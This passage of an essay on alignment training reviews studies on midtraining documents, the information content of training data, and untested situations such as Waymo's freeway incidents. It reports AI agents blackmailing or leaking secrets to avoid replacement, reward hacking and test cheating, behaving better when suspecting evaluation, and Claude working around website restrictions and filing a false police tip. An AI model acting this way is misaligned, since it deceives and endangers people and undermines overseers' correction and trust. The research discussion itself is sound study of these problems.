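Background documents may also help when the fine-tuning examples already demonstrate the right behaviour. Li and colleagues tested this with a model acting as a company's email agent. Its messages show that the company may replace it, and it could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The documents discussed a spec about self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations that followed the spec, with no email or other tools.

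The table gives the share of tests in which the models took misaligned actions. "Written reasoning" means the assistant in the examples wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents alone worked much less well than training on documents and then fine-tuning. In a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explained that these models, unlike the Llama models in the cheese experiment, had already had chat training before they received the documents. The documents therefore changed models that already had an established way of acting as an assistant.

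Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every size. On Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, the documents reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of about 60, so about 1,250 examples with the documents matched about 80,000 without them. The reduction was about 40-fold on Qwen2.5-32B and about 10-fold on Qwen3-32B with written reasoning.

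However, Qwen3-32B, among the largest models tested, did about as well without the documents, from fine-tuning with written reasoning alone, as the data-swamping objection predicts. But both versions took almost no misaligned actions, so the test could not reveal any difference that remained. A harder test might show whether the documents still mattered at that size. The researchers also trained only one model at each size.

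Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with ones that violated the spec. On Qwen2.5, replacing 2 per cent raised the rate of misaligned actions from 6 to 31 per cent in the model with the documents, and from 44 to 65 per cent in the model without them. At 20 per cent, the model with the documents took misaligned actions as often as the original model. Qwen3 got that bad only when 80 per cent of the examples violated the spec.

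So the documents gave only a little protection against bad examples. These results are more worrying than those from the shipping game, where the remaining examples were neutral. Here 98 per cent of the examples demonstrated good behaviour, yet the other 2 per cent raised the rate of misaligned actions by more than 20 percentage points in a situation unlike any of the examples.

### Stories about good and bad AI

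Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, investigated whether models pick up leanings from ordinary writing about AI, which includes plenty of science fiction about machines turning on people. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1 per cent of the training text was extra articles, stories and other documents in which AI systems face a temptation and act either well or badly. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI from the training text.

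The researchers tested the models by asking them to choose between two actions. One question was whether to make a successor AI loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Questions that the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
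| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The differences partly survived later training. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning on more than two million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time on the questions the documents covered, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

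This wasn't a very strong test of whether fine-tuning can override a leaning, because the safety examples mostly concerned people misusing AI, whereas the questions concerned AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. The leanings also didn't carry over in a simple way, since the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI ended up making fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

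In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested the same kind of documents on a larger model, the size of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

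On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. But the copies with good and bad stories differed substantially on only two of seven chat tests, some of which were based on real ChatGPT conversations, and the copy with *bad* stories did better on one of those two. In agent tests for covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies had similar average scores.

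The later data were mostly about mathematics and code and contained little evidence about whether an AI should deceive people, so this result does not show that they swamped the leaning. Either the stories never influenced behaviour in these tests, or training gradually removed the leaning without providing evidence against it.

OpenAI suggests another possibility, that the stories made alignment a more prominent topic for the model regardless of how the AI characters behaved. This would explain why both copies with stories did at least as well on the chat tests as the copy without them.

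Some evidence from a smaller model suggests that unrelated training can erase a leaning. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), 3,000 documents promoting compassion towards animals gave a model an advantage that disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-tuning. Such forgetting would make earlier leanings matter less, but it wouldn't ensure that the intended values replaced them.

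### Why do the results disagree?

The amount of text can't explain the disagreement by itself. OpenAI used about eight times as many document tokens as Li and colleagues, yet found much less effect on agents. Baines and colleagues varied the amount from 1 million tokens to 1 billion. Even large changes affected behaviour in the shipping game less than changing a small share of the fine-tuning examples did.

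The type of document probably matters more. Li and colleagues compared specs that had the same five rules but differed in how much they explained. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. More detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 per cent. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that researchers working on Gemini 3 Flash spent weeks without success before they found documents that worked. Those documents then helped on most of their safety tests.

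Later training also has to connect the assistant to the values in the documents. The fine-tuning examples in Li and colleagues' experiments demonstrated the same values the documents explained, whereas OpenAI deliberately included no safety training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this factor separately in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short comments in the voice of a well-behaved assistant to about a tenth of the documents in a model's pretraining data. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning answers didn't match that character.

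Minder and colleagues also found that comments added from the start of pretraining improved the models' choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but the same comments added only at the end did not. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 in one with 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text. Tice and colleagues, however, found that adding documents only in the last 1 per cent of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2 per cent when the documents were added late and 13.2 per cent when they were added throughout. Starting early may therefore matter only for some kinds of material.

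Researchers have found no simple relationship between model size and the effect of training data. In the shipping game, a few contrary examples changed the behaviour of models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was taught from documents that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context, and was then fine-tuned to give dangerous advice in that context. Outside that context, the 120-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 17 per cent of tests on other topics, compared with 41 per cent for a similar model trained without the documents. The method didn't work reliably on the 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family.

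There is better evidence that the type of later training matters. Baines and colleagues gave a Gemma model the charter documents and then trained it on shipping tasks where the charter and the profit rule selected the same crew. After ordinary fine-tuning, it followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a model without the documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew, possibly because finding the lowest price is easier than applying the whole charter without mistakes. The profit rule would then earn reward more often, even though both rules give the same answers when applied perfectly.

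But reinforcement learning doesn't always remove a leaning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, along with stories about admirable AI characters. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning and grew. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded success at reasoning problems.

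None of these studies combined Li and colleagues' documents and matching fine-tuning with OpenAI's reasoning training. That experiment would help show whether the disagreement comes mostly from the type of document or from the later training.

### Stated values and actual choices

A model can keep endorsing a value after fine-tuning has changed how it acts. In the shipping game, the charter model trained on 164 contrary examples usually went against the charter, but in conversation it recited and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that still followed it. Google DeepMind's early models had a similar gap between words and behavior while they were still learning traits. They could list the traits in the documents before they reliably showed them.

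Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more troubling gap when they studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to earn reward without doing what the task's designers wanted. A model that learns to reward hack can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents, totalling about 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

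After training on the documents, the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning taught it to hack, it misbehaved more widely than a model not trained on them. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, and runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36.

In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views that had no previous connection to it. This time the model adopted those views after it learned to hack. They conclude that documents create new associations more easily than they override old ones. In the first experiment, an association from pretraining survived a large amount of later text that contradicted it, which counts against any general claim that later data override earlier data.

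Fine-tuning examples that all show the right action may also fail to determine a model's motives. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in their tests. The rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and ethical reasons. Both sets of examples showed the assistant resisting temptation, so the number of correct actions can't explain the difference.

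In a set of examples that resembled the tests even less, the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests.

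## How many bits about goals does training data supply?

Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of one kind of data can improve a model as much as 85 million of another, so the size of a dataset is a poor measure of how much evidence about goals it contains. Mutual information is a better measure. With it, we can roughly compare how much information about goals each stage of training supplies with how much is needed to single out one goal.

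### Information about the goal

Think of training again as inference about which goal the feedback reflects, and call that goal $G$. Before any data arrive, the uncertainty about $G$ is its entropy:

$$H(G) = -\sum_g P(g) \log_2 P(g)$$

If $H(G \mid D)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after a learner sees the data $D$, the mutual information between the data and the goal is

$$I(G;D) = H(G) - H(G \mid D).$$

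Suppose a learner in CoinRun favours the right-hand end over the coin as the goal by three to one, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. Even a billion levels with the coin at the right-hand end supply zero bits, because both goals fit the reward equally well. One episode in which the agent touches a coin halfway along and immediately gets the reward supplies all 0.81 bits, because it rules out the right-hand end as the goal.

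The same quantity can also be written as

$$I(G;D) = H(D) - H(D \mid G),$$

where $H(D)$ is the total information in the data and $H(D \mid G)$ is what they would still contain for someone who already knew the goal. A billion CoinRun levels contain a great deal of information about where the obstacles are. Knowing whether the reward comes from the coin or the right-hand end doesn't make the obstacles any easier to predict, so the two terms are equal and cancel. Trillions of tokens of text also supply zero bits about a choice between two goals that give every token the same probability.

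Mutual information is an average over the possible goals, so it can be tiny when the prior is lopsided. If the prior favors one goal over another by a million to one, there are only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty to remove. But if the unlikely goal is the right one, it takes about 20 bits of evidence to bring the odds to even. The two measures agree when there are many equally likely goals. Choosing among a million of them takes about 20 bits on either measure.

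### Upper limits for one model

Training data can't supply more bits about a goal than it contains in total. We can estimate the totals for Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI published the details of every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The estimate for ordinary text needs a number of bits per token. Pachocki (2026) points out in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A token the model gave a one-in-eight probability takes 3 bits to encode. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses about 3 bits per token and checks this figure against GPT-4, whose parameters had room for roughly that many bits per token of training data.

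| Stage | Data | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 16.5 trillion |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens per run | 300 billion |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.2 billion tokens | 136 billion |
| Preference comparisons | 200,000 pairs | 200,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 768,000 episodes | 768,000 |

The first three limits are very loose. Much of the information in text, such as the name that follows "my sister is called", is useless for predicting anything else. The network also couldn't hold it all. If it stores 3.6 bits per parameter, as small networks did in experiments by Morris and colleagues, its capacity is about 115 billion bits, less than 1 per cent of the pretraining total.

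A preference comparison has two answers and a label for the better one, and the label contains at most 1 bit. If labels are right 75 per cent of the time, each one supplies only

$$1 + 0.75 \log_2 0.75 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits,}$$

which would reduce the total for 200,000 pairs to about 38,000 bits. Only about 11,900 of the pairs come from safety datasets, and at the same rate they supply about 2,200 bits.

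No human judged these particular pairs. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. They did this to improve reasoning, and it worked, but the labels show only which model is stronger. If both models flatter the user, the comparison supplies nothing about whether to flatter. (The preferred answers are also text from a stronger model, so the learner may get more than 1 bit from each pair. The extra bits are about how that model writes.)

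The reinforcement learning figure comes from 750 training steps, each with 128 problems and eight attempts at each problem. The model writes the attempts itself, so the reward is normally the only part of an episode that depends on what the developers want. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward contains

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p) \text{ bits}$$

on average. That is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 if it succeeds 10 per cent of the time and 0.08 if it succeeds 1 per cent of the time. About a fifth of the problems were general chat, for which another language model gave a score out of ten. Such a score can contain up to 3.3 bits, and allowing for this raises the limit to about 1.1 million.

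Even so, the preference labels and rewards together would fit in a file the size of a small photograph. Most of them concern mathematics, code and precise instructions, where an honest system and a schemer would give the same answers. The training stages that use them matter a great deal to the data-swamping objection because developers use these stages to reward some behaviours over others, but they supply millions of times fewer bits than pretraining.

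Pretraining data contains a lot of information about what people value, but much less about which of those values the model being trained should pursue. The same text describes saints, con artists and fictional machines that take over the world, so adding more of it doesn't necessarily push the model more strongly towards any one of them. Training on OpenAI's 340 million tokens of stories about AI (about a billion bits at 3 bits per token) had little effect on how a model acted as an agent.

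### Testing the one-bit limit

The estimate of 1 bit per episode also appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which tested one of its implications. LoRA trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. If reinforcement learning supplies very little information, even a tiny add-on should be able to store it.

Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, this supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training only an add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as training the full model. In supervised training, where every token supplies information, small add-ons fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. If each reinforcement learning episode supplies at most one bit, the reasoning model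 DeepSeek-R1-Zero got at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million episodes.

The information argument predicts the contrast between the two kinds of training. But the contrast doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed, since an add-on with 3 million parameters could hold far more than 320,000 bits.

The actual amount can also be far below the limit. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs in which a learner had to memorise a random number between 1 and $N$. The number of episodes needed stayed about constant when the learner saw the answer, but grew in proportion to $N$ when it learned only whether its guess was right. With 1,000 possible numbers, the answer contains about 10 bits. A guesser who never repeats a guess needs about 500 tries on average, so each try supplies about 0.02 bits. Goals could be similarly hard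 to learn if a model almost never behaves as intended, because thousands of failures may reveal little about the intended behaviour.

The limit depends on having a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. Rewards for intermediate steps can supply more bits. One success can also supply much more than 1 bit if it is unlikely enough. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, that success supplies about 20 bits, though the average per attempt is still tiny.

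*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) asks why reinforcement learning is so effective when a model may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before each reward. One possible answer is that a pretrained model needs very few bits because it already has most of what the task requires.

### Picking a goal from a list

That answer could apply to goals too. Suppose pretraining has given a model concepts of a million possible goals, including the intended one, and that training could direct its behaviour towards any of them equally easily. Picking one takes 20 bits. With labels that are right 75 per cent of the time, that requires

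$$\frac{20}{0.1887} \approx 106 \text{ comparisons.}$$

At this point, the data supplies, on average, as many bits as are needed to identify the right goal. The amount varies by chance, so finding the right goal 99 per cent of the time would take roughly 200 comparisons. Even a trillion candidate goals would only double the requirement. Olmo 3's training used 200,000 comparisons, far more than the data-swamping objection needs on these assumptions.

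The weak assumption is that every comparison splits the remaining candidates about evenly. Goals like "help the user" and "insult the user" disagree constantly, whereas "be kind" and "seem kind to whoever is rating" disagree much less often. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 15 of the 20 bits separate goals that disagree in one comparison in ten, another 4 separate goals that disagree in one in a thousand, and the last separates two goals that disagree in one in a million.

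| Part of the choice | How often the candidates disagree | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 bits | 1 in 10 | 800 |
| Next 4 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Last bit | 1 in 1 million | 5.3 million |

Nearly all of the data needed to single out one goal goes towards the last bit, which means deciding between the final two candidates. A dataset of 200,000 comparisons would reduce a million candidates to two, but the choice between them would still depend mostly on the prior. Whether that matters depends on how badly the unintended one would behave when the two eventually disagree.

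The calculation also assumes all the goals are equally easy to reach. If pretraining gave the intended goal a probability of one in a trillion, reaching it takes 40 bits, however short the list of goals is.

Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to choose a goal, but researchers have made similar measurements for abilities. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that could use a pretrained model's parameters to reach a given score on a task. The program's length didn't include those parameters, but it did include the compressed form of any prompt, training examples or parameter changes the program used.

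With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 72.2 per cent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. None of the pretrained models tested solved more than 29.6 per cent without help. A similarly short program improved a smaller model's translations from English into French. These results support the idea that a pretrained model needs only a few bits to point it towards something it can already do.

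Going from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent took a program of about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2 per cent. If goals work in the same way, a few thousand bits might produce a system with roughly the right goal, but getting the unusual cases right might take far more.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues may have missed shorter programs, so their figures are upper limits. But the figures include only the length of the finished program, not the information used to find it. The researchers chose the best results from many attempts, using full training sets and test scores. Someone choosing a goal for an AI would need a test that could identify the right one.

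### Goals the model doesn't represent

If pretraining hasn't given the model a concept of the intended goal, later training has to supply a description of that goal as well as select it. Suppose the description is a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes. At 0.19 bits per comparison, supplying it would take about 5.3 million well-placed comparisons, 26 times as many as Olmo 3 had.

There is no accepted estimate of how many bits it takes to describe human values. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each containing at most 2 bits, which suggests a ceiling of about 6 billion bits for whatever part of our values is inborn. Most of the genome has other functions, so the true figure could be much lower. But a genome needs a body and a society to develop into a person, and people learn many of their values, so a complete description could also exceed 6 billion bits. This range is too wide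 to show whether the labels supply enough bits.

However, the objectors can reasonably reply that a million bits is only about one part in 16 million of the pretraining total. If even that small share of the text were informative about what people value, pretraining could supply the description, and later training would only have to select it. This numerical version of the abundance claim makes it seem unlikely that a large language model would lack the right concept entirely, at least for familiar values such as honesty.

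Training could still give the model a goal that is close to the intended one but different from it. The model may have separate concepts of honesty, of what people call honest, and of what raters reward as honest. Abundant text helps it learn all of these, so pretraining can add candidate goals as well as improve them.

### Which goal do the bits favour?

Mutual information measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the goal behind the feedback. It doesn't depend on whether that goal is the one the developers intended, so AlphaZero would get just as many bits per game about what to pursue if its reward were reversed.

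By the formula for a noisy label, a label that is right 25 per cent of the time supplies 0.19 bits, as many as one that is right 75 per cent of the time. Random errors that cancel out slow learning, but consistent errors lead the model to learn something other than what was intended.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and in 9,800 of them an honest model and a flattering one would choose the same answer. Graders get 97 per cent of these right. In the other 200, the flattering answer is pleasant but false, and the graders prefer it 150 times. Their overall accuracy is high, at almost 96 per cent, but the 9,800 comparisons provide no information that favours one goal over the other.

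Now suppose each hypothesis predicts that a label will agree with its own goal 75 per cent of the time. One label then triples the odds one way or the other, which is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The flattering goal gets 150 of these labels and the honest goal gets 50, so the net evidence for flattery is

$$(150 - 50) \times 1.58 \approx 158 \text{ bits.}$$

That would overwhelm even a prior of a million to one in favour of honesty. Here the data swamp a good prior.

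Reinforcement learning can have the same problem when a task's test has a loophole. In Olmo 3's training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the eight. If all the rewards are equal, it discards the group because there is nothing to learn from it. If the model can't solve a coding problem honestly but can trick its tests, seven honest attempts might fail and get 0 while one cheating attempt passes and gets 1. The average is 0.125, so training strengthens the cheating attempt by 0.875 and weakens each honest one by 0.125. On an easy problem where honest attempts and cheating both pass, the algorithm discards the group. Selecting informative episodes makes training more efficient, but it also selects those where cheating has an advantage.

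Ettinger and colleagues saw milder effects of pursuing one reward too far. When they rewarded the model only for following instructions precisely, it got better at that but scored lower on a chat benchmark. When they trained it on a mixture of tasks, it did well on both, although it earned less reward in each area during training. They suggest that the mixture prevented some over-optimisation. Preference training also helped only up to a point, and then made the model worse. These test scores don't show that the model had a bad goal, but they do show that more of the same feedback can make a model worse and that a different kind of feedback can help.

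The Goodfire essay that warned about raters who reward agreeableness grew out of a 2026 forum exchange about whether AI systems need a better way of learning from few examples. It argues that alignment fails to generalise mainly because of label errors, bugs and unforeseen strategies, not because it needs too much data. Abilities survive such mistakes because almost any training task rewards competence. If someone accidentally trains a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it will still learn a lot. Even fooling a supervisor can make a model cleverer. But only feedback about human values can teach a model to have them, so other training can't make up for errors in that feedback.

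In an illustrative example from the exchange, suppose a system with human-like empathy spends 0.03 per cent of its reasoning wondering whether its overseers approve of it, when it should be doing mathematics. If it therefore earns 0.0003 points less reward per episode than a colder system, the difference over 768,000 episodes is about 230 points. For the idealised learner that Elliott and colleagues describe, this amounts to about 330 bits against empathy.

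I doubt that real training is nearly that sensitive. The mice in the grid worlds kept heading for an empty corner even when doing so lost them far more reward than that. A network that is insensitive to small differences in reward may fail to learn the intended goal from rare examples, but it may also be unaffected by rare flaws in the reward. In both cases inductive bias has more influence, which helps only if that bias is benign.

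The objectors can accept that quality matters more than quantity and still be optimistic. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that if a model needed fewer examples, people could check each one more carefully. If a few hundred comparisons were enough, experts could discuss every label for a day. The participant hoped that a model might simply connect its behaviour to a concept of human values it already had, but thought that today's models tend to learn many special cases instead.

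Inductive bias might also help a network ignore some errors in its training data. "Be honest, except on topics where raters prefer flattery" may be a more complicated rule than "be honest", much as addition with arbitrary exceptions is more complicated than plain addition. But this argument works best for errors with no common pattern. When raters prefer flattery, "say what the rater wants to hear" is also a simple rule, and it fits the errors better than "be honest" does.

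Developers can sometimes change what a flawed reward teaches without removing the flaw. If the instructions forbid a loophole, rewarding its use is evidence for a disobedient goal. If they permit it, obedient and disobedient models would both use it, so the reward supplies almost no bits about which goal to learn. This may explain why telling a model that reward hacking is acceptable can stop it from misbehaving elsewhere. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* quotes Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who calls the link between reward hacking and malicious behaviour "avoidable" and sees this as a reason to think alignment is solvable. The commentary agrees that the result is hopeful but doubts that it will carry over to every future AI system, since some may not be built on language models. Timing may matter too, since Jose and Stastny's attempt to give permission in advance backfired.

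## Which situations does training data leave out, and can they be added?

Training data can favour one goal over another only if it includes situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. It may lack such situations for three reasons. Some are rare, so even a huge dataset contains few of them. Some depend on technology or abilities that don't exist yet. Others are too dangerous to set up for real, and a system may recognise an imitation as a test. Collecting more data of the same kind helps only with the rare situations.

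### Rare situations

Suppose a developer tests a system in $n$ situations, chosen independently and at random from those it will meet in deployment, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the limit is one failure in 100, and with 3 million it is one in a million.

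To show with the same confidence that we should expect at most one failure in a deployment of a billion conversations, the developer would need 3 billion trials without a failure, three times the size of the deployment.

Another estimate tells us how much of deployment a dataset has missed altogether. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Sort $n$ observations into types, and let $N_1$ be the number of types that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen type is

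$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

To see why, imagine that each observation in turn had arrived last. Its type would have been new only if no other observation shared it, which is true of exactly $N_1$ observations.

For example, a developer might sort a million conversations and find 2,000 types that appear only once. About one future conversation in 500 will be of a type missing from the data. If the developer collects ten times as much data, many of those 2,000 types will appear again, but other types will appear for the first time. If 8,000 types now appear only once, the chance of meeting a new type has fallen from 0.2 per cent to 0.08 per cent, a factor of only 2.5. If this pattern continued, reducing the chance by a factor of ten would take about 300 times as much data.

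These numbers are invented, and the estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts the conversations, since no two are alike. A network may also handle an unseen type well. The estimate counts an unfamiliar recipe the same as an unfamiliar opportunity to empty someone's bank account. Still, it shows why an enormous dataset can leave out many situations.

### Situations that don't exist yet

Both estimates assume that deployment will continue to have the same mix of situations as the data. They give no information about a situation that can't occur until something changes.

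New abilities in the system can create new situations, just as new technology can. If a model can't find security flaws, the question of whether to exploit one never arises. Once it can find them, a familiar request such as "get this program working" may raise that question.

Herd (2026), in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, argues that the usual distinction between familiar and unfamiliar situations is too crude, because it matters how far a situation is from the training data and in what direction. Herd illustrates this with a neural network that learns to recognise forks from pictures of forks with three and five tines. A fork with four tines isn't in the training data, but it falls between examples that are. A fork with six tines resembles the examples in most ways but goes beyond them in one. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far from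 the examples in several ways.

Herd treats the hope that a chatbot's training will generalise to running the world as belonging roughly to that last category. A situation can also be new because the system thinks of something new. Herd imagines an otherwise excellent AI that notices humans are only a tiny fraction of the beings whose welfare might matter. Its training to be helpful and harmless may never have determined how it should treat the rest.

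### Situations too dangerous to stage

Nobody will give an AI system control of a national power grid just to test whether it would hand control back. Developers can simulate a grid, but a system that recognises the simulation may behave better there than it would with a real grid.

This is already a practical concern. The financial news site Upstox describes an Anthropic report in which Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation, and generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected that it was. Anthropic called the effect moderate and didn't think it was hiding important problems, because the company had improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings, and observed the model in pilot deployments.

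The rule of three shows how much less tests could reveal if the system recognises them. Suppose a system passes all 3,000 staged tests, so its failure rate appears to be below one in 1,000. If it recognised 90 per cent of them and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere, only 300 tests are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to one in 100. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no upper limit. The developer usually doesn't know which case applies.

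### Driverless cars and closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has one of the longest public records of any AI system that works without direct human control. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In an analysis of five metropolitan areas, it found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 82 per cent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,030.

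This is good evidence for the objection, because city driving is full of small surprises and a system can evidently learn to cope with most of them.

The same cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes. Waymo describes the early incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow down near them. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

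The problem came back, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) describes three cars entering a construction zone on Highway 101 and, in a separate case, a car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were forming a blockade. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

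Nobody has established that missing data caused the incidents. The recall report's section for the cause is blank, but elsewhere in the report Waymo attributes the incidents to cars failing to recognise a construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A lack of examples could explain the failure to recognise the zone. But if a car recognises the zone and still gives too much priority to avoiding another hazard, more examples would correct this only if they reflected the right priorities.

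The crash record and the freeway incidents may also concern largely different kinds of driving. In an earlier edition of its safety data, Waymo specified that its human benchmarks were for surface streets, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A long record on city streets is weak evidence of how often a car will enter a closed freeway lane.

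The incidents also came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but the cars share a driving system, so cones that confuse one car may well confuse others. Copies of a language model also share their parameters, so a billion conversations with one model may provide far fewer than a billion independent tests.

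### Language models as agents

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested leading language models as autonomous agents. Some took harmful actions in simulated scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. One of these scenarios is the email-agent test described earlier, in which a model discovers that its company may replace it.

Li and colleagues point out several differences between this test and the simple conversations they used for fine-tuning. The agent uses tools and must track a long series of messages. It comes across the opportunity to misbehave instead of being asked about it by a user. Behaving well also has a downside for the agent, because it has to accept its own replacement. A model could answer every question about ethics correctly in a short chat without encountering this combination.

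Missing data probably contributed to the misbehaviour, since fine-tuning on suitable conversations reduces it, especially after midtraining. But missing data isn't the whole explanation, because when Kutasov and colleagues added examples that closely resembled their tests, these helped only a little unless the assistant also explained its values.

According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company also believes that the blackmail came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This is compatible with the explanation based on missing data. Pretraining may have given the model a tendency to behave like fictional machines, and later training may have contained too little about such situations to correct it.

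A third case took place outside simulations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

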